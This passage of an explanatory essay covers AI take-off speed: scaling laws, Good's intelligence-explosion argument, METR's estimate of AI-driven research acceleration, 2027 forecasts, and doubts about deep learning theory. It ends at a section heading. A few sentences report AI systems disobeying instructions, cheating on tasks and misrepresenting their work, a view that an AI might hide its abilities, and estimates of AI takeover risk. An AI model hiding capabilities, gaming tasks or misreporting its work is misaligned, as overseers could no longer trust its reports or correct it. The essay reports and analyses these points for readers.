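# Speed of AI take-off and the risk of overestimating how quickly deep learning will be solved

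## What an AI take-off is and what it would mean to solve deep learning

An AI take-off is the transition from artificial intelligence about as capable as human experts to AI far more capable than they are. Its speed is measured by how long the transition takes. The more capable AI is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in practically every intellectual field, and guesses at the time needed to reach it range from hours to decades. Nearly all the systems people have in mind when they make these guesses use deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Some researchers expect AI to take over the improvement of deep learning within a few years and then accelerate it sharply. Others think researchers understand deep learning too poorly to support that forecast. The two groups disagree about facts, but they also use "solved" for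 quite different achievements, and evidence for one of these is often taken as evidence for another.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, commonly hundreds of billions of them in large modern networks. A language model takes in text, cut into words and word fragments called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) breaks any deep learning system into four components: an architecture (the shape of the formula), a dataset, an objective that measures performance, and a rule for updating the weights.

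Training repeats one cycle for each batch of text. The computer runs the batch through the network and compares the predictions with the tokens that came next. It summarizes the comparison in a single number, the loss, which is high when the network gave the true tokens low probabilities. It then calculates the gradient, which consists of a slope for each weight that measures how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Finally, it moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, subtracting from each weight the learning rate times that weight's slope. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 becomes 0.48.

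Pre-training runs this cycle over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, including grammar and chemistry, without anyone programming these in. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards and uses scores as its training signal. The model produces whole attempts, such as a proof or a computer program, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, another model or a script that runs the program against tests. The update makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring ones less likely. Because this method doesn't need examples to copy, it can take a model past anything its human teachers wrote down, but only on tasks where somebody can score attempts reliably.

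### What a scaling law predicts

For pre-training, researchers can forecast fairly well what a bigger budget will buy. A scaling law is an empirical formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute, the computing power that goes into it. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and used the results to design a larger one, Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those data points from a published chart and refitted the curve:

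L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calls the constant 1.8172 the irreducible loss. It remains however large the network or dataset is, because text is never wholly predictable. The two fractions are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data.

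The refitted curve recommends about 20 tokens per weight, so a network with 1 billion weights would be trained on about 20 billion tokens. Making both numbers ten times larger multiplies the compute by about a hundred, because compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. Making both ten times larger again multiplies it by another hundred.

| Weights | Tokens | Relative compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
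|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.53 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 0.31 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.96 | 0.14 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes a little over half of the avoidable loss. It is remarkable that an investor can know this in advance. But further improvement is expensive, since the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by only 0.18. The bottom row is also an extrapolation, because the largest models in Hoffmann's experiments had somewhat over 16 billion weights.

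A scaling law is a curve fitted to data points, and the fit can be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the optimizer used to fit Hoffmann's published curve had stopped too early. That curve implied about 70 training tokens per weight, although Hoffmann's team had trained Chinchilla on 20, and other researchers had already built on its constants. Even the corrected formula does badly on five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight. Researchers were still fitting the same equation in 2026, in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), whose title gives a condition for trusting it beyond the data. The formula predicts average error on text, but not whether a given drop in loss brings, for instance, the ability to design a good experiment.

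### Good's argument

A scaling law describes training with a fixed recipe, but research also improves recipes. The idea that such research might accelerate itself is decades older than today's networks. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, that should include machines better than itself, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".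 Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes this condition, but many retellings omit it.

Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but not how quickly. If every machine improves on its maker but each gain is half the size of the one before, the gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2, and there is no explosion. If the gains instead stay the same size and each takes half as long as the last, the waiting times add up to a finite number, so in theory improvement becomes unlimited by a fixed date. Good's premises allow both cases. Present-day authors call this loop of machines building better machines recursive self-improvement. They call it a software intelligence explosion when better algorithms, data and code sharply accelerate it without additional hardware.

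Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. His guess that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up much better. He also thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, but deep learning has come a long way without that. He declined to speculate about later machines because other machines would design them, using principles of their own.

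### Timelines and take-off speeds

A timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI arrives, and take-off speed is how fast things change after that. Someone who expects expert-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence in 2050 has a short timeline and a slow take-off. If they instead expected expert-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence six months later, they would have a long timeline and a fast take-off. Some people do combine short timelines with a slow take-off. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for that combination (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people in all areas). In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who expect AGI soon are not much alarmed by it because they combine very short timelines to AGI with very long timelines to AI transforming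 the real world.

The traditional measure of take-off speed, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra objects that both terms are hard to define precisely. Someone with a less demanding definition of AGI dates its arrival earlier and so reports a longer take-off than someone with a stricter one, even if they both expect the same events.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids both terms. Take-off is gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so even a gradual take-off would be much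 faster than present growth. Doubling in one year requires 100 percent. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, works out where the boundary lies if AI labor simply adds to human labor. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to 100 percent of human output, which has already doubled the total once. Even a yearly tripling of AI output would therefore narrowly count as gradual.

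Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, does not expect this. When he and Christiano debated the question in 2021, Yudkowsky's main forecast was that economic growth would stay near 5 percent a year until a sufficiently capable AI abruptly killed everyone. Growth could stay at that level because regulation could keep weaker systems out of the economy, and an AI able to hide its abilities might do so until it no longer had to.

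Christiano expects warning before an incredibly intelligent AI arrives because a slightly worse one should come first and should itself be powerful enough to change the world. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse AI would come first but denies that it would be that powerful. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, the almost-critical pile was good for very little. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80 percent slower, and chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of the human impact. Christiano answers the last example by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness and are unlikely to leave a large, easy gain unused for long. Yudkowsky replies that a small change in brain design still opened up a very wide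 range of abilities at once, so such changes exist and can be found.

Alexander fairly complains that people can trade such comparisons forever. The reply about selection weakens the chimpanzee case as evidence, but it does not show that AI research has no thresholds. Christiano is not certain of the gradual view either. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance, and the comment with the tripling example raises that to 40 or 50 percent.

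Other measures track AI's abilities more directly. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress in this model is continuous, but the whole transition takes at most about four years.

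In February 2026, Cotra proposed measuring take-off by progress in physical technology. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and similar fields over the past 20 years or so. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields in 2028. On the fast view, AI research enters a runaway feedback loop within months, and the resulting systems produce technologies worth centuries of human effort in months, weeks or even days. On the "slow" view, the loop also needs robots and factories to build every part of what AI runs on, so the change takes years, with visible signs beforehand. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect no take-off at all, with automated science making research modestly faster or only keeping it from slowing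 down.

Cotra's measure covers what most people would care about: weapons, medicines and machines. But on the fast view, physical technology barely changes during the software explosion, so someone who watched only this measure wouldn't see the take-off until its decisive part was over.

### Three things "solved" can mean

Each of these forecasts assumes something about how far deep learning will get, and people often express that assumption by calling deep learning solved or nearly solved. "Solved" can mean several things, and the Chinchilla curve helps distinguish them because people have used it and corrected it but failed to explain it.

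Deep learning is solved as an engineering problem if current methods are enough and only need more scale and refinement. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (Hoffmann et al., 2022) provided scaling curves that made building a better language model largely a matter of training a model with 70 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight and paying for the run. It is far less clear whether superintelligence can be reached the same way, because the loss could keep falling as predicted while some necessary ability never appeared.

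Deep learning would be solved as research if AI systems could improve it without human researchers. The correction of the curve is an example of this work. Somebody had to notice that the methods in one paper gave incompatible answers, recover the data from the colors of a chart, refit the equation and, with help from the original team, trace the error to an optimizer that had stopped too early. An AI system that can do this on request has automated one task, but automating the research would also require AI systems to decide which problems are worth the compute and to invent new training methods, all without human involvement.

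Deep learning would be solved as theory if we had a tested theory that explained and predicted what trained networks learn and do. We don't have one yet. Nobody has derived the exponent 0.3478, for example, which Besiroglu and colleagues measured. Simon and colleagues are confident that a theory is coming, but write that no framework can yet robustly predict such exponents in advance from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. The obstacle is that there are too many weights and gradients, interacting in too many ways, even though an experimenter can record every one of them.

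These achievements can arrive separately and in almost any order. Steam engines ran before thermodynamics existed, and airplanes flew before aerodynamics was mature. Simon and colleagues point out that both machines helped bring about the theories that later improved them. A theory can also be complete while the engineering falls short. Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of every heat engine, and a theory of deep learning might likewise prove that the current recipe can't reach superintelligence, however much compute it uses. People found most of the present methods by trial and error, and AI systems might automate research by doing the same thing faster, even if nobody could explain the results. They might even do so while the current recipe was inadequate, and then find the missing idea.

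There is one exception, which depends on where the bar for engineering is set. If the current recipe is enough to build AI that beats experts in every field, it is also enough to build AI that does AI research, which is one of those fields. Good made the same inference. It doesn't establish when this would happen, and AI research could be among the last fields in which AI beats experts.

Of the three, a rapid take-off through Good's loop seems to require only the automation of research, meaning machines that build better machines, whether or not anyone can explain why they are better. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even this would not be enough for superintelligence. Other skeptics doubt that research can advance very far without theory. Success in engineering alone could produce expert-level AI on a short timeline without a rapid take-off, if each further gain required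 a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

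## The case that a rapid take-off is near

If a rapid take-off needs only the automation of AI research, then its date depends on how much of that research AI systems already do, how fast their share is growing and how much this speeds up progress. People who think a take-off is near point out that AI companies have begun to measure all three. The argument's best-known supporters helped write Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of them therefore know the work first-hand, and some have a commercial interest in people believing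 that it will succeed.

They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think the evidence suggests that automating AI research could cause one, but they repeatedly call that evidence preliminary. Several forecasters have since gone further and expect the decisive steps in 2027.

### How automated research would speed itself up

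The argument starts from the fact that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate this field before most others. Nearly all the work happens on computers, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as a lower loss or a faster program. AI companies also have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and the first to automate it gains an edge over the rest.

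Once a single AI system can do an expert's work, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ today. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens a day that OpenAI has the computing power to generate by the 500,000 or so that they count as one researcher's working day. The second figure is the average number of tokens models produced on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours. Because the tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

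This rough count of workers assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as present ones. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, OpenAI would still have 200,000 additional researchers.

Better systems then enlarge this workforce. If a new method halves the cost of running a model, the company can run twice as many copies on the same machines, and if a new model is more capable, each copy gets more done. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. At those rates, the same budget would buy a hundred times as many workers in eight months to two years. For comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.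 Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, so growth from software alone would be slower.

The speed comes from the last step, in which improvements feed back into the loop. A company can use a better model for research almost as soon as it has one, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction before it can be used. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a software intelligence explosion.

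Earlier technologies have also sped up their own development without causing an explosion. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues answer that people remained necessary at every turn of that loop, while AI systems are replacing them in a growing share of it, so each advance speeds up more of the process than the last one did. They also suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That seems right, but it supports a rapid take-off less than it appears to, because ten times as many researchers might not help as much as losing nine in ten would hurt. The newcomers may duplicate one another's work or have to wait for its results. Chan and colleagues list this problem among the frictions that could stop the loop, together with scarce compute and data, long training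 runs and tasks that AI can't do. They judge, on mixed evidence, that the loop could overcome these frictions.

### What the companies say about their own research

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tracks the share of all its R&D work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

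A rise of 25 percentage points in five months is extraordinary, but a share of work doesn't measure a gain in speed. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and AI did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The gain becomes enormous only when the remaining share is very small, and the last tasks are likely to be the hardest for AI. The figure could also rise without people handing over any of their old work, if cheap AI labor led the company to run many routine experiments it would previously have skipped. On the other hand, the figure leaves out AI's contribution to work that people supervise closely.

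OpenAI gave its own account in September 2026. By then, its systems were routinely completing R&D tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper. But a system that completes such tasks can still fail at others of the same length. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If staff can choose which tasks to delegate, a company will see many successes but still need people for the remaining tasks.

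There are also signs that AI can do more than carry out instructions. Chan and colleagues cite systems that found better solutions than human experts to a problem in AI safety research, and others that in some situations predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would work. One automated pipeline generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main event. Chan and colleagues also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. These faults add work in research because somebody has to check the results.

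### METR's measurement inside Anthropic

A company can automate a great deal of work without making faster progress. The evidence that moved forecasters most in late 2026 directly addresses this possibility. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published this evidence on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study in which METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the study for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic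 staff and examined internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

The main public evidence that a rapid take-off is near is an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. In a METR chart that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models gain about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimates the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

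Under other reasonable methods of calculation, METR's estimate of the ratio ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of its later acceleration an illusion, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The internal models, which outsiders can't test, are hard to reconcile with that pattern, and adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

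The take-off argument depends on the cause of the acceleration as much as on its size. If Anthropic had just bought computers faster or invented one good training method, the gain would not be self-reinforcing. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. As 凤凰网 reports, METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the evidence.

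New methods are a serious rival explanation for faster progress because they have sped it up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People devised that approach, so faster progress alone is poor evidence that AI is causing the acceleration.

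METR may have had better evidence on this point, but readers can't examine it. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason, that the material could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and METR had the right to disclose that the redactions affected its findings. But the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public has little more than METR's judgment on the question that divides optimists about speed from skeptics. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets that Anthropic removed the reasoning behind this conclusion.

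Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report that the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

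That number has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra adds that if each acceleration produces the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is indeed naive, because METR measured only one change of pace, which isn't enough to tell whether the pace will keep changing.

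### Longer and longer tasks

METR also compares AI systems with people by the length of the tasks they can do. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Chan and colleagues, using METR's data up to early 2026, write that time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months but have doubled about every three months since 2024. At the faster rate, they grow sixteenfold in a year. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure.

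Chan and colleagues calculate that if the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems could do tasks that take people several months, which is how long many AI research projects take. They call the extrapolation tentative.

A model with a time horizon of, say, 20 hours would fail half the tasks of that length, so a company couldn't leave it alone for 20 hours and rely on the result. If a project needed ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrected the failures, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. It's also unclear how long the time horizon would have to be before a company no longer needed engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that perhaps no finite time horizon would be enough, and they looked for other ways to forecast the automation of coding.

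Time horizons are also limited by the tasks used to measure them. The results of these tasks must be checkable, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgment, which Newsroom America describes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing good tests is an ordinary part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on the case for a rapid take-off. However, it comes from one organization's staff judging one kind of design, and the models that failed are improving quickly at almost everything else.

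### Forecasts for 2027

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, to publish a new forecast within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts the arrival of two kinds of AI. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, roughly, a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the best researchers in the world without any AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters expect that SAR "will likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

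They start from the doubling of pace that METR reports and its guess at how much of that is due to AI, and infer that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Speeding up progress that much takes far more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since faster staff still have to wait for experiments. They then extrapolate from this in several ways.

| What they extrapolate | When SAR arrives | Main assumption |
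|---|---|---|
| Research taste, the skill of choosing what to try | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without speeding up further |
| Anthropic's figures for how much R&D work AI does | Late 2027 | The remaining work yields at the same pace |
| The extra research speed that comes with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | The earlier date assumes that AI gave no real help a year ago |
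| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed correctly |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) | The model describes the feedback correctly |

Most of the dates fall within a year and a half of the forecast, but the methods are less independent than they look in a table. Several rely on data from one company, and the last starts from METR's estimate. If AI's true contribution to the pace of progress were 1.2, the case for February 2027 would disappear. In August, even the most aggressive version of the full model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters responded by keeping the few simulated histories that did contain such a speed-up and basing their forecast on those. That is reasonable if one still trusts the model, but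 a surprise this large is also a reason to trust it less. Lifland and colleagues agree that the model went wrong somewhere and describe their search for the cause as highly preliminary. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the fastest progress of the group. In August he gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By late November, when he debated the economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil, he expected superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, writes that Kokotajlo sees a greater than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 percent and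 has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both considered the difference small, since even a one-in-five chance would call for a serious plan.

Paul Christiano's forecast carries particular weight because he defended the gradual side against Yudkowsky in 2021. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel (2026) introduced the interview, *Paul Christiano*, by saying that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, on the current trajectory and without any slowing down, that "we could have superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year". The wording is Patel's and describes what AI would be able to do. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives Christiano's lower figure for AI actually taking over. His older one-in-three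 estimate for a fast take-off was a separate forecast, about take-off speed rather than timelines.

Some people who largely accept the argument still think these dates are too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would still be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks the shift toward shorter timelines is broadly right, but that many people should have made it months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

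### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Forecasters who write about take-off are a small group, and many of them know one another. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought views from a wider group for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research and what that would look like, how companies and governments would and should respond, and what the risks and remedies were.

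Participants widely agreed about the early stages, and seventeen described much the same path, in which AI helps with programming, then works more independently, and finally does research. One company researcher said that a model really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". In four interviews, people proposed tracking progress by the length of tasks AI can complete, from the one or two hours that systems could manage then to research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, Chan and colleagues wrote that the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, so AI may already be much of the way to 40-hour projects, at least on some kinds of task.

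People agreed only up to the point where AI becomes an autonomous developer. Nearly everyone was willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated research, but their views on its timing and speed differed greatly. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The people closest to the newest systems may know more about them, but they have also chosen to work where people believe in rapid progress, and their employers depend on it.

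Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They weren't a representative sample, so this doesn't show that 80 percent of AI researchers agree. Field and colleagues found seven participants through their publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops, and ten through personal connections and recommendations. People who had given the subject little thought had little chance of being invited, and some who consider it nonsense probably declined. Field and colleagues also had an AI model, Claude, sort participants' positions from the transcripts for several of the comparisons between groups. The study is useful for showing why participants held their views and where they disagreed, but it can't settle who was right. The participants also spoke before the acceleration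 that METR measured.

### The premise that carries the argument

Everyone in this debate can accept that AI will write more code and run more experiments. A rapid take-off also requires that systems of this kind, or successors they can help build, be able to do everything essential to improving deep learning. If they couldn't do some necessary part of the work, millions of copies would soon finish the rest, and further progress would depend on human researchers doing that part.

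The premise is reasonable, since AI has acquired many of the abilities that people said it lacked. Automated researchers could also start without every ability and look for the missing ones themselves. But the premise is an inference from the trend so far, and Chan and colleagues admit that they have no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Someone who expects a take-off in 2027 would see this as one more engineering problem for the automated researchers, but a skeptic would ask how they could solve it when nobody can yet explain how the networks learn what they do.

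## The case that deep learning is too poorly understood for that forecast

Long before anyone forecast a take-off in 2027, researchers were complaining that nobody knew why deep learning worked. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won the Test of Time award for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts how Rahimi used the acceptance speech to say that machine learning had become "alchemy". Researchers had more and more tricks that worked well in practice, but they understood these tricks very poorly.

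In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun called Rahimi's charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before their theory, and that demanding theory first had already done harm. Because neural networks offered no guarantee that training would succeed, the field dropped them for more than ten years and worked on methods with proofs, despite ample evidence that the networks worked.

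Neural networks have since succeeded far beyond what theory can explain, as LeCun's history would suggest, but Rahimi's description still fits. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science". They call present understanding primitive and say that theory plays little part in daily practice. All 14 are theorists who believe that a theory is coming, so they have no reason to exaggerate the gap. They call this theory learning mechanics and expect it to describe how training moves a network's weights, as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects. It would predict averages over many weights instead of following each one. Their five lines of evidence that such a theory is coming also show how far theorists have got.

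### Networks that theorists can solve

An ordinary network alternates between multiplying by weights and applying simple nonlinear functions. Removing the nonlinear functions leaves a deep linear network, which can't represent anything that a single layer couldn't. Nobody would use one, but it still learns in an interesting way, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out exactly how in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

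Suppose the data contain a pattern that links inputs to outputs with strength s. In the simplest case, the network represents this pattern with two weights in a row, a and b. What it has learned so far is their product, u = ab, and it has finished when u equals s. If the two weights start out small and equal, and the learning rate λ is small, then

du/dt = 2λu(s − u)

where t counts training steps. Learning is slow at first because u is small. It is slow again at the end because little remains to be learned, and it is fast in between. Now take two patterns, with strengths 4 and 1. Let u start at 0.001 for both, with a learning rate of 0.001. The solution that Saxe and colleagues found gives these figures:

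| Training steps | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| 3,500 | Nearly 100% | 52% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 96% |

In a network that learns about living things, the strong pattern might separate animals from plants and the weak one robins from canaries. The network learns the strong pattern while it seems to have learned almost nothing of the weak one, then learns the weak one quickly. Saxe and colleagues saw similar curves in a small nonlinear network, but warned that the resemblance probably depends on the task. Networks in practical use also often learn simpler functions before complex ones. That may help explain why they work on new data, since simple patterns are less likely to be noise. But practical networks are nonlinear in both their inputs and their weights, and theorists have solved only special cases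 of such networks.

Theorists can also simplify a network by imagining that each layer has infinitely many neurons. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon compared this to a gas. The motion of a hundred colliding molecules is hopelessly hard to calculate, but a roomful of them obeys a simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature.

How much each neuron in a network changes during training depends on how the designer scales the output as the layer widens. Suppose n neurons feed the output, training must raise the output by 1, and all the neurons shift by the same amount. If the designer multiplies each neuron's contribution by 1/√n, each neuron has to shift by only 1/√n, or 0.01 in a layer of 10,000. The wider the layer, the less each neuron changes, even though the network as a whole still learns. Theorists call this lazy learning. It turns training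 into a linear problem that they can solve, and they can also predict how well the network will do on new data. But neurons that hardly change can't learn to detect anything new, and the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

If the designer multiplies by 1/n instead, each neuron has to shift by 1 however wide the layer is. This is rich learning, in which the neurons adapt to the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues showed the difference by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. With a high output multiplier, the error fell while the weights barely moved. With a low one, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. Rich learning is the realistic case, but it is much harder to analyze.

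### Laws found by measurement

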